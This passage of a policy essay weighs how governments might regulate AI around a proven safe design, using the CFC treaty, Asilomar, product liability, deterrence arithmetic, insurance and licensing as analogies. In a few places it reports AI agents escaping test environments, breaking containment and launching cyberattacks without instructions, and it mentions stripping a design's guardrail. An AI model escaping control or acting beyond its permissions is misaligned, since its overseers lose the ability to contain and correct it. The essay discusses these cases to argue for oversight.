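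Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, tested these accounts by counting patents and scientific articles. She listed 14 chemicals that experts had considered the best candidates to replace CFCs, and compared them with 28 industrial chemicals that were unrelated to ozone but had followed similar trends before 1987. After the treaty, each substitute appeared in about 21 more US patents a year than the comparison implied, an increase of almost 400%. Scientific articles rose by more than 500%. She found smaller increases, about 135% for patents and 180% for articles, with a different method that combines the comparison chemicals into a closer match.

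Dugoua found no rush to patent the substitutes when governments signed the treaty. Patents rose gradually from 1989, and 87% of the companies that filed them had never patented a substitute before. If companies had invented the substitutes earlier and kept them secret, she argues, they would have patented them immediately, before a competitor could. DuPont and its competitor Allied did file some influential patents within weeks of the treaty, so they probably had a head start on a few technologies.

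The study is good evidence that regulation prompted most of the research, but it can't isolate the effect of the 1987 treaty because Dugoua's estimates also include the stricter amendments that followed. Pielke's facts are compatible with Dugoua's findings. Chemists had known about the most promising molecules for decades, and manufacturers abandoned their research around 1981 because the substitutes would have cost two to five times as much as CFCs and no government seemed likely to require them. Companies still had to find out whether the chemicals were toxic, how to make them cheaply and how to adapt millions of machines.

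So negotiators in 1987 had strong candidates but few finished products. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) report in *There's Money in the Air* that the industry conceded before the treaty that it could develop substitutes within five years, which greatly strengthened the case for a phase-out. The negotiators needed good reason to think companies would succeed, and they had it well before the research was done.

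Like HFC-134a in the early 1980s, Scientist AI has been described in detail but not produced at scale. But chemists could tell from a molecule's structure that it would probably work as a coolant, whereas nobody can yet tell from Bengio's mathematics how well a Scientist AI would perform. A successful small model might give legislators the kind of confidence that the negotiators in Montreal had.

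The treaty's example also suggests starting with modest requirements and tightening them as technology improves. Dugoua thinks the treaty succeeded because each binding step led companies to innovate, which made the next step cheaper. An AI law could similarly start with systems that engineers can already verify, such as dam controllers, and extend to general systems later. But halving CFC production roughly halved the damage from new emissions, whereas most of the danger from AI may come from a few very capable systems. If so, a law that left those until last would do little good in the meantime.

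### When the safe choice is a mistake

Companies introduced CFCs in 1928 as a safe design to replace refrigerants that could poison people or catch fire. Benedick notes that CFCs passed the usual industrial tests and that their makers declared them completely safe. But nobody had considered what they might do thirty miles above the ground.

Something similar happened to their replacements. Many manufacturers switched to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which were on the EPA's list of safe substitutes, according to a legal summary on JD Supra. HFCs don't damage ozone, but they trap a lot of heat. In 2015 the EPA moved some of them to its list of prohibited substances. Two years later, a federal appeals court ruled that the agency could not force companies that had already switched to HFCs to switch again, because the law was about ozone. Congress had to pass another law, in 2020, before the EPA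 could phase HFCs down.

A law that approved one AI design by name could go wrong in the same way. Developers would have little reason to look for a better one, and would have invested heavily in the approved design by the time researchers found a flaw in it. They might also stop watching their systems closely because the government had called the design safe.

The usual remedy is to specify a result and let companies choose the method. In *Why and how to regulate Frontier AI?*, Bengio supports this approach, arguing that the science is too young for rules to prescribe particular ways of testing or protecting AI systems, and that rules should instead push companies to invest in finding them.

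This is harder for AI than for pollution. An inspector can measure the gases from an exhaust pipe, but nobody can measure an AI system's chance of causing a catastrophe. An agency that can't check the result will be tempted to approve the method. It could instead treat the safe design as a benchmark, accept any other design with evidence at least as strong, and make every approval expire after a year or two. The agency would still face difficult comparisons between different kinds of evidence, such as a theorem about one system and two years of testing on another, but it could correct a mistake without waiting for a new law.

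### Weakened bacteria and the end of a moratorium

A safe design also lets officials allow work on condition that people use the design, rather than ban the work or leave it unregulated. Biologists took this approach in the 1970s, soon after learning to splice genes from one organism into another. Some feared that a bacterium carrying genes from a cancer virus might escape and infect people. In 1974 leading researchers agreed to suspend the work until they understood the hazards.

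In February 1975 they met at Asilomar, in California, to decide how to resume. They agreed that most experiments could proceed if researchers contained them well enough, and that riskier experiments needed stronger containment. This would include physical barriers, such as sealed cabinets and special laboratories, and biological ones, such as bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory.

The National Academy of Sciences' *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975) linked biological and physical containment. If researchers could show that a strain was much less likely to survive, they might be able to work with less physical protection, which gave them a practical reason to develop safer bacteria. They had to test a weakened strain rigorously before relying on it. According to the encyclopedia article *Asilomar Conference*, the meeting established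 a general sense that the burden of proof rested with scientists.

The conditions came before the safe design was ready. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, took about a year to produce a suitable strain, which he called χ1776. It needed a nutrient that human intestines don't supply, so it would die if someone swallowed it. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the research, issued its guidelines in 1976 and approved the strain for experiments that required strong biological containment. The standard allowed no more than about one in 100 million of the bacteria to survive outside the laboratory.

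χ1776 was also slow and difficult to grow, so it had a safety cost, and competition soon tested the rules. In 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, were racing a team at Harvard to copy the gene for insulin. They used a piece of carrier DNA that the NIH had not yet certified, and afterwards destroyed the results and started again with an approved one. The guidelines bound only institutions that received federal research money, so private companies could ignore them.

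Asilomar is good evidence that a safe method can help end a moratorium quickly. It is much weaker evidence that conditional permission prevents disasters, because the danger turned out to be far smaller than people feared. The NIH relaxed its rules from 1979, and most researchers went back to ordinary laboratory strains.

AI developers would find it harder to copy the survival standard. Curtiss could put his bacteria in a hostile environment and count the survivors, but LawZero can't calculate the main quantities in its theorem. The NIH could also withhold grants from anyone who broke the rules. The leading AI companies rely on private money, so a government would need another way to enforce its conditions.

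### OpenAI's proposal for rising limits

In November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed something similar for superintelligence. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they call for limits on how capable it becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that a developer would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable.

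As at Asilomar, developers would get more freedom if they improved safety. Altman and Brockman also accept part of the race-to-the-bottom argument, since they want shared rules so that cautious companies don't fall behind. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models "at a real competitive cost" in September, after an agent escaped its test environment.

OpenAI's proposal leaves out most of what made the Asilomar rules usable. Constantin points out that it does not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies comply, or what would happen to one that didn't. It also doesn't say what an adequate safeguard would be, whereas the biologists knew they needed weakened bacteria even before they had made them. A safe design could fill that gap. If researchers had shown that a design was safe up to a certain level, that level could be the limit for everyone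 who used it, and developers with weaker evidence would have to stop sooner.

OpenAI favours perplexity as a measure of capability. It indicates how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. A model that always gave a probability of one in ten to the word that came next would have a perplexity of 10, and one that always gave one in five would have a perplexity of 5. The measure is simple, but it could miss a dangerous change, because turning a model into an agent with a program like Auto-GPT would leave its perplexity the same.

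Altman and Brockman doubt that a safe design would justify removing the limits altogether. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes their warning that even perfectly aligned AI could be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. On this view, the evidence for a safe design should get stronger as systems become more capable. That seems right when the evidence comes from weaker models.

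### Safer designs in court

Unlike an agency, which has to decide in advance what is safe enough, a court can wait until someone is hurt. In much of the United States, someone who claims a product's design was defective has to describe a reasonable alternative design, meaning another way of making the product that would have reduced the danger at an acceptable cost. The American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and scholars, adopted this test in its 1998 summary of product law. Some states use other tests, such as whether the product was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect.

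Suppose a safer design would have cost a developer $200 million and reduced the chance of a $10 billion accident from 5% to 1%. It would have prevented $400 million of expected harm, so a jury could reasonably conclude that the developer should have used it. If the design had cost $2 billion, the developer would have a good defence. Juries rarely do this arithmetic explicitly, but they weigh the same costs and risks.

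A safe design would most help someone suing an AI developer. Today her expert witness would have to argue that someone could have built a safer system, and the developer would reply that nobody has. The Texas Supreme Court considered a similar dispute in *Boatland of Houston v. Bailey* (1980). In 1973 a fishing boat hit a tree stump and threw its driver into the water, then circled back with its motor running and killed him. His family argued that the boat should have had a kill switch to stop the motor when he fell out. The seller presented evidence that such switches weren't available when it sold the boat. The jury found for the seller, and the court held that the evidence was admissible.

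A few years later, when kill switches were common, the seller would have had a much weaker case. A published safe design would similarly weaken an AI developer's defense in a lawsuit, even if no company had adopted the design. The developer could not defend itself just by showing that its competitors build AI the same way. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held a tugboat company responsible for losing two barges in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive weather reports. Few tugs carried such radios, but the court said that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device.

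A developer's best defence might be that the safe design is a different product. In *Dreisonstok v. Volkswagenwerk* (1974), a passenger injured in a Volkswagen van argued that an ordinary car would have protected her better. The court refused to compare the two, because buyers choose a van for its space. A company that sells AI agents could say the same about a Scientist AI that only answers questions. The design would therefore be more useful in court if LawZero could turn it into a working agent.

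Lawsuits could also discourage research into safer designs. If a company discovers one and doesn't use it, its records become evidence against it, so its lawyers may prefer that it not look for one. That gives governments and nonprofits another reason to fund this research and publish it.

Liability is still weak against catastrophes because they could cost more than any developer owns. But insurers would probably act before one happened. They could charge higher premiums to developers who refused a safe design, which would make recklessness more expensive.

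### Companies that profit from the rule

DuPont is the standard example of a company that came to support a ban on its own product. In the mid-1970s it had more than half of American capacity for making CFCs and nearly a quarter of the world's. It helped found an industry group in 1980 to resist further rules, but in September 1986 it announced that it would support international limits.

Maxwell and Briscoe explain the commercial reasons. CFCs had become a cheap commodity with low profits. DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and few competitors had the skill to make them. But customers would not pay that price while CFCs remained legal, so DuPont needed governments to create the market. Customers also would not resist very hard once they had no choice. If the coolant in a $500 refrigerator cost $2, a tenfold increase would add only $18 to the price.

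A DuPont manager later told MIT Sloan Management Review, in *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker*, that in his industry "you make money at the beginning and the end of a life cycle". Limits on CFCs raised their price and created a market for their substitutes.

But DuPont's support had limits. It wanted 20 to 30 years for the transition, while the EPA wanted ten. In a March 1988 letter quoted in the campaign report *Du Pont*, its chairman told senators that the evidence did not call for dramatic cuts. Within three weeks, after a scientific panel had linked CFCs to ozone loss over much of the northern hemisphere, DuPont promised to stop making them. But Smith (1998) found that the company was still producing some in 1995, and that it started spending seriously on substitutes only in 1988, once the treaty guaranteed a market for them.

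DuPont also changed its mind after the threat of regulation had appeared. Its managers expected strict American rules whatever they did, and preferred an international treaty that would bind their European competitors too. So a company with a safe design may be a useful ally for legislators who are already close to acting, but it probably won't start the campaign for regulation.

AI companies also have more to lose than DuPont did. CFCs made up only about 2% of DuPont's sales, whereas a company like OpenAI depends on its most advanced models. The most likely equivalent of DuPont is a developer that has fallen behind with ordinary models and could recover if the law favoured a safe design it owned. The leading developers would then oppose the rule, and could plausibly accuse the company of using safety to get rid of competitors.

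That accusation might be correct. Regulatory capture can weaken rules, as when Benedick and his colleagues found an official European negotiating instruction on the letterhead of Atochem, a French maker of CFCs. Capture can also produce rules that favor one company. The Intercept (2018) reported that Chemours, which DuPont had spun off in 2015, sought the EPA's help in promoting its newest coolants and fending off more environmentally friendly options.

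Even without any improper influence, the ozone treaty favoured large chemical companies. Small producers, especially in developing countries, could not make the substitutes because they were too complicated. Their governments asked for access to the technology. In 1990 rich countries created a fund to help, but refused to make companies license their inventions. A rule that required a patented AI design could shut out small developers in the same way. Legislators could avoid this by requiring the owner to license the design on fair terms before the rule takes effect. The risk would be smaller if the design came from a nonprofit such as LawZero, which has no AI business to protect.

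DuPont couldn't control what governments or customers did next, either. Congress taxed the extra profits from CFCs and scheduled a ban on HCFC-22, then the most widely used substitute. Electronics manufacturers switched to cleaning their circuit boards with water, or stopped cleaning them, so they never needed DuPont's replacement.

The treaty's technology panel is one model for using companies' knowledge without letting any one company decide the outcome. According to Parson, its organisers set up a separate group for each use, such as refrigeration or foam. Most of the experts came from companies that used the chemicals, and the organisers at first excluded the makers of CFCs. Sellers of alternatives wanted a fast transition, but the companies that would have to pay for it did not, and both knew enough to challenge weak claims. The panel often found that countries could cut back on the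 chemicals faster than people had thought, and it was usually right.

An AI panel could include banks, hospitals and insurers as well as developers. But Parson warns that companies stopped sharing information openly when a judgment could bring one of them a large gain or loss. Rival AI laboratories would be in that position if they assessed a design that belonged to one of them, so the panel would need enough experts from outside the industry to reach a judgment without the laboratories.

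### Rules that came before the invention

If the law can require a technology only once someone has developed it, companies may decide not to develop it. California ran into this problem with smog. Under a 1960 law, the state would require exhaust controls on new cars once it had certified at least two devices. Carmakers said they could not have any ready before the 1967 models. In 1964 the state certified four devices from independent manufacturers, and the carmakers soon announced that they could fit their own to the 1966 models.

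In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the carmakers of conspiring since 1953 to delay pollution controls. The carmakers settled without admitting it. Whether or not they had conspired, the law had given them a reason to go slowly, and the law worked only because outsiders had no such reason. AI developers would have a similar reason to go slowly if legislators promised to regulate as soon as someone found a safe design.

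Governments can avoid this by setting a requirement that nobody can yet meet, which is known as technology forcing. The CFC phase-out is a disputed example. TU Delft's *Innovation by Disaster* summarises an argument by Karel Mulder that governments mostly steered companies by changing the conditions they worked in, rather than forcing them with targets for future technology. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, likewise argues that companies' control of the substitutes limited what governments could do.

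American limits on car emissions are a clearer case. In 1970 Congress required carmakers to cut carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons by 90% by 1975, and nitrogen oxides by 90% by 1976. No company knew how to do this affordably, and Lee Iacocca of Ford warned that the law could halt production. By 1975 most new American cars had catalytic converters, which turn much of the pollution into less harmful gases. Carmakers met the hydrocarbon limit in 1980 and the carbon monoxide limit in 1981.

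So the law worked, but several years late. The government repeatedly postponed the deadlines, and in 1977 Congress relaxed the limit on nitrogen oxides. Carmakers did not meet the original limit until the 1990s. An engineer, Eugene Houdry, had already patented a catalytic converter in the 1950s, but the lead in petrol ruined it. The law gave companies a reason to solve the remaining problems, including getting the lead out of petrol.

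Technology forcing can fail when the required technology is further from being ready. In 1990 California required that 2% of the cars large manufacturers sold there in 1998 produce no emissions. Batteries did not improve fast enough, and the state dropped that requirement in 1996.

These cases are evidence against waiting for a finished safe design before regulating AI. In both the CFC and catalytic converter cases, companies already had a promising idea but did little with it until a rule was coming. But the cases also suggest that a deadline is unlikely to hold if no method is within reach. Officials postponed the car limits because they weren't willing to shut down the car industry. If a deadline for AI arrived and nobody had a safe design, enforcing it would mean stopping the most advanced development, and officials would again hear that China was about to take the lead.

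Legislators could combine a deadline with California's earlier approach. The law would set a date after which developers of the most capable systems must show strong evidence of safety, and would bring that date forward if anyone demonstrated a safe design sooner. Developers would have a reason to look for a safe design because the deadline would come whether or not they found one. If they were too slow, an outside group such as LawZero could trigger the requirement by demonstrating one first, as the makers of the four devices did in 1964.

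## Why rules would still be needed against those who build unsafely

A legal deadline makes sense only if some developers would otherwise ignore a safe design. Such a design protects people only from the systems built with it. If nineteen of the world's twenty most capable groups adopt it and the twentieth loses control of a system built without it, the other nineteen suffer too. Bengio told the US Senate in 2023 that even if researchers solve the technical problem, "we will need to ensure that all actors adopt such precautions".

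If each of the twenty groups independently had a 5% chance of rejecting the safe design, the chance that at least one did would be 64%. A law that cut each group's chance to 1% would lower that to 18%. Reducing the number of groups would also help. In his FAQ, Bengio estimated that restricting access to superhuman AI by a factor of 1,000 would lower the overall risk by almost the same factor.

### Who would turn down a safe design

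Non-adopters would have different motives, and penalties would work better on some than on others.

| Non-adopter | Why it builds unsafely | Would a penalty work? |
|---|---|---|
| Careless | It never checks whether its methods are safe | Usually, once it knows the rule |
| Competitive | It knows the danger but fears losing the race | Yes, if the penalty outweighs the advantage |
| Overconfident | It thinks its own system is safe already | Yes, unless it also thinks nobody will catch it |
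| Malicious | It wants to cause harm | Rarely |
| Wants AI to replace people | It regards loss of control as a success | Hardly ever |

Most companies that refused would probably be careless, competitive or overconfident. A year after the FAQ, Bengio argued in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that companies might not choose to build safe AI, because profit and public safety often conflict, as they did for fossil fuel companies and the makers of the drug thalidomide. Because the risks of AI are so uncertain, developers can also easily persuade themselves that they will solve the safety problem in time. Research Money's *AI development is like speeding in a car* quotes Bengio's warning that without rules, competition favours "the people with less ethics".

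In his Senate statement, Bengio said that some AI researchers had publicly expressed a wish for AI to replace humanity because they value intelligence above everything else. He thinks that deliberately working towards this should be a crime. He told Wiblin that someone with this aim could defeat a safe design by removing its guardrail or by telling the AI to "fend for yourself".

The threat of prison won't deter someone who expects their AI to kill everyone, since no court would be left to convict them. But that person needs chips, electricity, money and engineers, and most of the people who could supply them want to live. A criminal law could deter those suppliers, and it would let the police intervene before the system was finished. The same applies to terrorists.

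### How large a penalty has to be

Deterrence means preventing an act by making its expected penalty larger than its expected gain. If *q* is the chance that inspectors catch the offender, *F* is the penalty and *G* is the gain, a penalty deters when

*q* × *F* > *G*.

In the invented race between two states, *g* is the handicap from using the safe design. A state that sees no risk in its own system expects to gain 100*g* by building unsafely while its rival builds safely. The table shows the penalty that would cancel this gain.

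| Handicap *g* | Gain from building unsafely | Penalty if inspectors catch 1 in 4 | Penalty if they catch 1 in 2 | Penalty if they catch 9 in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 30 | 120 | 60 | 33 |
| 0.10 | 10 | 40 | 20 | 11 |
| 0.05 | 5 | 20 | 10 | 6 |

If inspectors catch one offender in four and the handicap is 0.3, the penalty has to exceed 120, which is more than the whole prize of 100. Confiscating everything the state had won would not be enough. When the handicap is 0.05, the penalty has to exceed only 20. A safe design with a small handicap therefore makes deterrence feasible, but a penalty is still needed, because without one this state would build unsafely for a gain of 5.

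A state is easier to deter if it accepts that its system has a 10% chance of causing a disaster. At a handicap of 0.3, it gains only 14 by building unsafely, so a penalty of just over 56 would stop it. At 0.05, it needs no penalty. When the handicap is small, penalties matter mainly for states and companies that don't believe in the danger.

Overconfident people may also underestimate the inspectors. A state that thought inspectors had only a one-in-twenty chance of catching it would ignore any penalty below 100, even at a handicap of 0.05. Inspections therefore have to be visible as well as effective.

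Someone also has to impose the penalty. A court can fine a company, but only other governments can punish a state, perhaps by refusing to sell it chips. That would hurt their own companies too, so they are more likely to carry out a small threat than a large one. If building safely is only a small handicap, a milder penalty is enough to deter unsafe building, which makes the threat more believable.

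### Rewards instead of penalties

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) compared punishment with reward in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*. They used Han's race model, again with unsafe teams moving 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, so rules help if the chance of a setback is between 33% and 78%.

In this version, the teams police each other. A safe team can slow a rival that has just skipped precautions, for example by reporting it or refusing to share research with it, or speed up a rival that has just taken precautions, by lending it staff or knowledge. Either response also slows the safe team.

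When the chance of a setback is between 33% and 78%, punishment usually reduces unsafe behaviour more than reward does. Punishment can work even if it slows the punisher as much as the offender, but reward works only if it speeds up the recipient more than it slows the giver. If a reward adds 3 units of speed and slows the giver by 1.5, teams that give rewards have an advantage over unsafe teams once the chance of a setback is above 44%, whereas ordinary safe teams need it to be above 78%. But safe teams that accept rewards without giving any do better still, so teams that give them remain rare.

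When the risk is below 33%, effective punishment can lead to over-regulation, but rewards don't. Han and colleagues therefore recommend rewards when nobody knows how dangerous a technology is, and strong penalties when the danger is clearly high, as with new aircraft and medicines. Counting harm to bystanders would again justify strict penalties at much lower risks.

A government could reward developers of safe AI with cheap computing power. In the invented race, when the handicap is 0.05, the reward has to exceed only 5, because a state that builds safely is certain to receive it. A penalty has to exceed 20 if one offender in four is caught. But the government would have to reward every developer that complied, while a penalty that deters everyone never has to be imposed. A developer could also collect the reward and secretly build an unsafe system, so the government would still need inspectors.

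### Why the courts can't wait for a catastrophe

The penalties in these examples are for building unsafely, whether or not anything goes wrong. A law that punished builders only after a disaster would deter them much less.

Suppose a company worth $500 billion has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $5 billion. If a safe design would remove the risk for $20 billion, the company would lose money by adopting it, even though the design would prevent expected harm worth five times its cost. The company would face no lawsuits at all if the disaster killed everyone.

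Lawyers call a company that can't pay for the harm it causes judgment-proof. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that compulsory insurance can restore some of such a company's lost incentive to prevent harm. The insurer charges for expected losses in advance, so the company pays for its risks every year instead of only after an accident. If the law required $100 billion of cover and the chance of a claim that large was 1% a year, the annual premium would be at least $1 billion. If a safe design cut the chance to 0.1%, the premium could fall to about $100 million, saving the company $900 million a year.

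Governments would have to make the insurance compulsory, because a company has little reason to insure against losses it would never have to pay for. Trout cites studies that found companies took less care to avoid environmental damage when they couldn't pay for the damage, and that there was some improvement when the law required insurance.

Insurance can also make people careless, since someone else pays for the damage. Whether it reduces harm overall depends on how well the insurer watches its customers. Car insurers jointly fund an institute that develops safety technology and rates how well cars protect people in crashes. In other industries, insurers have charged too little to win business, or encouraged customers to tick boxes and hide information.

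Trout works for a company that insures AI, so he has a stake in the answer, but he favours only a narrow requirement to insure against catastrophes, which ordinary policies usually exclude. A specialised insurer, ideally owned jointly by the leading developers, would cover all of them and could pay for shared safety research. A developer could not use an insurer it owned alone, because it would then be insuring itself.

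Even this plan leaves large gaps. An insurer can also go bankrupt, so it can't cover a disaster that costs more than its reserves. It would struggle to tell a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk for a technology with almost no history of catastrophes, although good evidence for a safe design would help. Trout accepts that insurance can reduce accidents but not deliberate attacks.

### Permission before training

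Licences and audits apply before any damage is done. *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, given on 23 September 2026, called for governments to license the most advanced AI as they do medicine, aviation and nuclear energy, and to require liability insurance. Developers would have to show independent experts that a system was safe to train as well as to release. Bengio told the Council that AI agents had recently escaped their containment and launched cyberattacks without instructions, so a check just before release could come too late.

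Officials can't know how dangerous a system will be before it is built. In his Senate statement, Bengio suggested using computing power as a rough guide, because the most capable systems had needed the most training. Developers would register training runs above a certain size, and regulators would adjust that threshold as methods improved. He also wanted each advanced system to have an off-switch that the regulator could trigger and the developer could not reverse. He said governments know where uranium is and should likewise know where the most advanced models and the chips to train them are.

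Chips are easier to track than software because only a few companies can make the best ones. In his 2024 post, Bengio described proposals for chips that would run only code approved by an authority that all parties had chosen. He noted that this would fail if someone found a way to train AI with far less computing power. It would also fail if someone stole a finished model, since using or modifying a model takes much less computing power than training it. A licensing system therefore has to include strict security at the laboratories.

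A safe design would make inspectors' work harder in one respect. They can check compliance with a moratorium by finding out whether a data centre is training anything large. If the law allowed safe systems, they would also have to find out what kind of system it was training. A Scientist AI might look just like an ordinary model from outside the building, so a developer could get a licence for a Scientist AI and train an ordinary model instead. To prevent this, inspectors would need access to the code and data, or data centres would have to use chips that can run only the licensed system.

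### A treaty and a coalition

A national licence can't stop a developer in another country. In his 2024 post, Bengio writes that a treaty can succeed only if the parties have a common interest in it and each can verify that the others comply. He thinks all countries share an interest in avoiding extinction, but that governments won't act on it until they understand the danger. Verification is difficult because software is easy to copy, change and hide.

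Bengio suggests studying the Baruch Plan, under which the United States offered to share nuclear research with the Soviet Union in 1946. The two sides never agreed because the Americans wanted inspections in place before they gave up their bombs, and the Soviets wanted the bombs gone first. An AI treaty could fail in the same way if each side insisted that the other slow down first.

The parties don't have to trust each other's intentions. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes a pact with shared warning signs and brakes they can enforce. She argues that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained. If a safe design's handicap is small enough, as in the stag hunt described earlier, a state that understands the danger needs only modest confidence, which imperfect inspections might provide.

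In the April 2026 interview, Bengio proposed starting with a coalition rather than the whole world. Its members, probably democracies at first, would adopt his treaty's promises of safety, restraint and shared benefits. He prefers a coalition to a single government or company because a varied group is less likely to abuse its power if one member turns bad. He thinks countries such as Canada, Britain and Australia, together with the EU, could overtake the leading laboratories by specialising in safety.

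The Logic quotes him as saying that Canada is "too small by itself" to have influence and should be forming partnerships. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power alone can match American or Chinese AI, but that together they can keep some control over their technology. They may also have allies inside the American companies. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* (2026) quotes an unnamed policy advocate who said that people at several leading developers wanted middle powers "to step up to the plate".

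Such a coalition would mostly bind countries that aren't close to building the most dangerous systems. To influence the United States and China, it would have to offer or withhold something. In 2023 Bengio suggested that countries that refuse to sign an agreement might lose access to the AI supply chain. Some members could make that threat, since a Dutch company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. But cutting off the United States would severely harm its allies, and China already has reason to develop its own machines.

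Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) reports that middle powers increasingly recognise the need to cooperate. When world leaders called for restraint at the United Nations in September, Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed the calls on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, but said the situation required practical solutions. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues, however, that rapid progress towards global rules may become possible only in a crisis. If that is right, governments should work out the treaty's terms and test its inspections beforehand, because they won't have time during the crisis.

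One listener to the interview with Bengio would reverse the order he expects. They thought Scientist AI was more promising if a global ban on superintelligence came first, because developers would then have a reason to converge on the safe approach. The history of CFCs gives this some support, since the treaty came before most of the research on substitutes. But if the ban comes first, a safe design can't be what makes it politically possible.

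### Whether the market would do the job

If a safe design is also the better product, companies may adopt it without a law requiring it. Competitive firms would switch for profit, and careless ones would probably copy them. If Scientist AI performs as well as Bengio hopes, most developers would adopt it without the threat of penalties.

But customers mainly pay for safety that protects them. Trout finds that markets discourage accidents that hurt a product's buyers much better than accidents that hurt outsiders. A driver will pay for good brakes, but a company that buys an AI agent gains almost nothing from a slightly lower chance of a global catastrophe. If the safe agent is even a little slower, the company may well buy a less safe one.

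Companies added lead to petrol to stop engines from knocking. There were less harmful ways to do this, but companies developed them only after legislators had changed the incentives, according to an article by Anja Kaspersen, Kobi Leins and Wendell Wallach that Howard (2023) quotes in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*. Howard, an AI researcher who opposes licensing, uses the example to warn that a bad solution is hard to remove once someone profits from it. The warning applies to unsafe products at least as well as to bad laws.

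Market incentives also can't stop people who want to cause harm. If the safe design were better in every way, few people would break a safety law, and the law could require less of everyone else. But officials couldn't tell in advance who would break it, so they would still have to inspect every group capable of building a dangerous system.

### Safe AI as a defence

Another argument is that many safe AI systems could protect people from a few unsafe ones. Howard argues that most people aren't criminals, so if everyone had access to powerful AI, far more of it would be used for defence than for attack. Experts in computer security and biology could use it to find and fix weaknesses.

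Bengio replies that greater numbers don't guarantee a successful defense, because some attacks are much easier to launch than to stop. Someone could develop a biological weapon in secret and release it everywhere at once, and the disease would spread while defenders searched for a cure. Armies have rarely used such weapons, partly because the disease could infect their own side, but that risk wouldn't deter an AI whose goal was to eliminate people.

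Rules and defences work better together, because even a very good defence can fail if it faces enough attacks. If defenders have a 99% chance of stopping each attack, and the attacks are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 63%. If rules reduce the number of attacks to 10, the chance falls to about 10%.

Bengio wants both regulation and a defence in case it fails. In his Senate statement he said that regulation was unlikely to give perfect protection, and proposed several government-funded, nonprofit laboratories in different democracies. They would share their research, so that if one lost control of its AI or criminals stole it, the others could help to defend everyone. A safe design matters more to this plan than to licensing, because a defensive AI that the laboratories can't control is another threat. Bengio acknowledges that the plan could also start the race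 it is meant to guard against, if the laboratories push ahead before they know how to build AI safely.

### Howard's objection to licensing

Howard thinks licensing would be ineffective and could leave people less safe. He reasons that a powerful AI model is a general tool, like a computer or a pen, so nobody can guarantee that it will never do harm. A regulator who wants that guarantee has to keep the full model inside a few companies and let everyone else use a restricted service.

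The people with the full model would then have a great advantage over everyone else. Anyone who wanted power would try to get access to such a model by joining one of those companies, bribing an employee, stealing a copy or training a new one. In 2023 Howard put the cost of training a leading model at about $100 million, which many companies and most governments could afford. Volunteers could also combine their gaming computers over the internet to train one. He argues that a government would have to monitor everyone's computer to prevent that. The law would keep powerful AI from honest people but not from companies, spies and criminals.

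He would regulate how people use AI instead. Anyone who wanted to connect it to a power station or a chemical laboratory would have to disclose this and might need an audit first. Governments would also secure dangerous equipment, such as machines that print DNA. These precautions are sensible whatever other rules exist, and they would hinder even a criminal with a stolen model.

Howard also claims that developing a model can't cause harm because a model does nothing until someone uses it. That claim is hard to maintain because in 2026, agents reached external computer systems while their developers were still testing them. Howard could count testing as use, but then his own rules would have to apply inside the laboratories, where they would look much like the licensing he opposes.

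Licensing can also be useful without catching every offender. Illegal developers can't easily buy 100,000 advanced chips or hire hundreds of leading researchers. Bengio expects secret projects to have less money and fewer top scientists than legal ones, which would slow them down and give defenders time. This argument applies well to criminals and small companies but poorly to governments, which can hide a large project behind military secrecy.

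Regulators can also avoid monitoring personal computers as long as dangerous AI requires enormous data centres, but that may not last. If the number of chips needed for a given capability fell tenfold every two years, a system that takes 100,000 chips today would take 1,000 in four years. Regulators would then have to monitor many more buildings or accept that many more people could build such a system. Chip monitoring may therefore give people time to develop better defences, but it probably can't keep an old capability out of reach forever without the surveillance Howard fears.

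His warning about power is harder to answer. A licensing board would decide who could build the most powerful technology in the world, and the largest companies would have every reason to influence it. Some people who take AI catastrophe seriously share this worry. In the discussion under *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (Tabarrok, 2024), the AI researcher Richard Ngo thought that very strict regulation could cause a catastrophe, either through totalitarianism or because governments might be worse than companies at making AI safe.

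Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes about economics, argued there that companies often take better care of the future than politicians do. A farmer about to retire won't ruin his soil, because that would lower the price of his farm, while a politician about to leave office has no similar asset to protect. This incentive works when a buyer can see the damage and the damage costs less than the farm is worth. Like liability, it fails for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth, because the company can't lose more than its full value.

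Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, replied to Tabarrok that he also expected companies to capture the regulators, but thought having no regulation would be worse. He wanted rules that are hard to corrupt, and proposed requiring developers to tell the public what their internal systems can do, what goals those systems are supposed to have, and why anyone should believe they have them. Such a rule would make secret projects illegal without giving a board the power to choose the winners. But in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, publishing capabilities makes a close race more dangerous, so the disclosures about safety would be more valuable than those about capabilities.

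A safe design would answer some of Howard's objection. Under Bengio's proposed limits, a licensing board could approve any number of companies that used the design, and it would be hard to justify refusing one that had good evidence of safety. The board still couldn't let everyone download the full model, because the evidence wouldn't cover how people might modify it.

### If everyone adopts it

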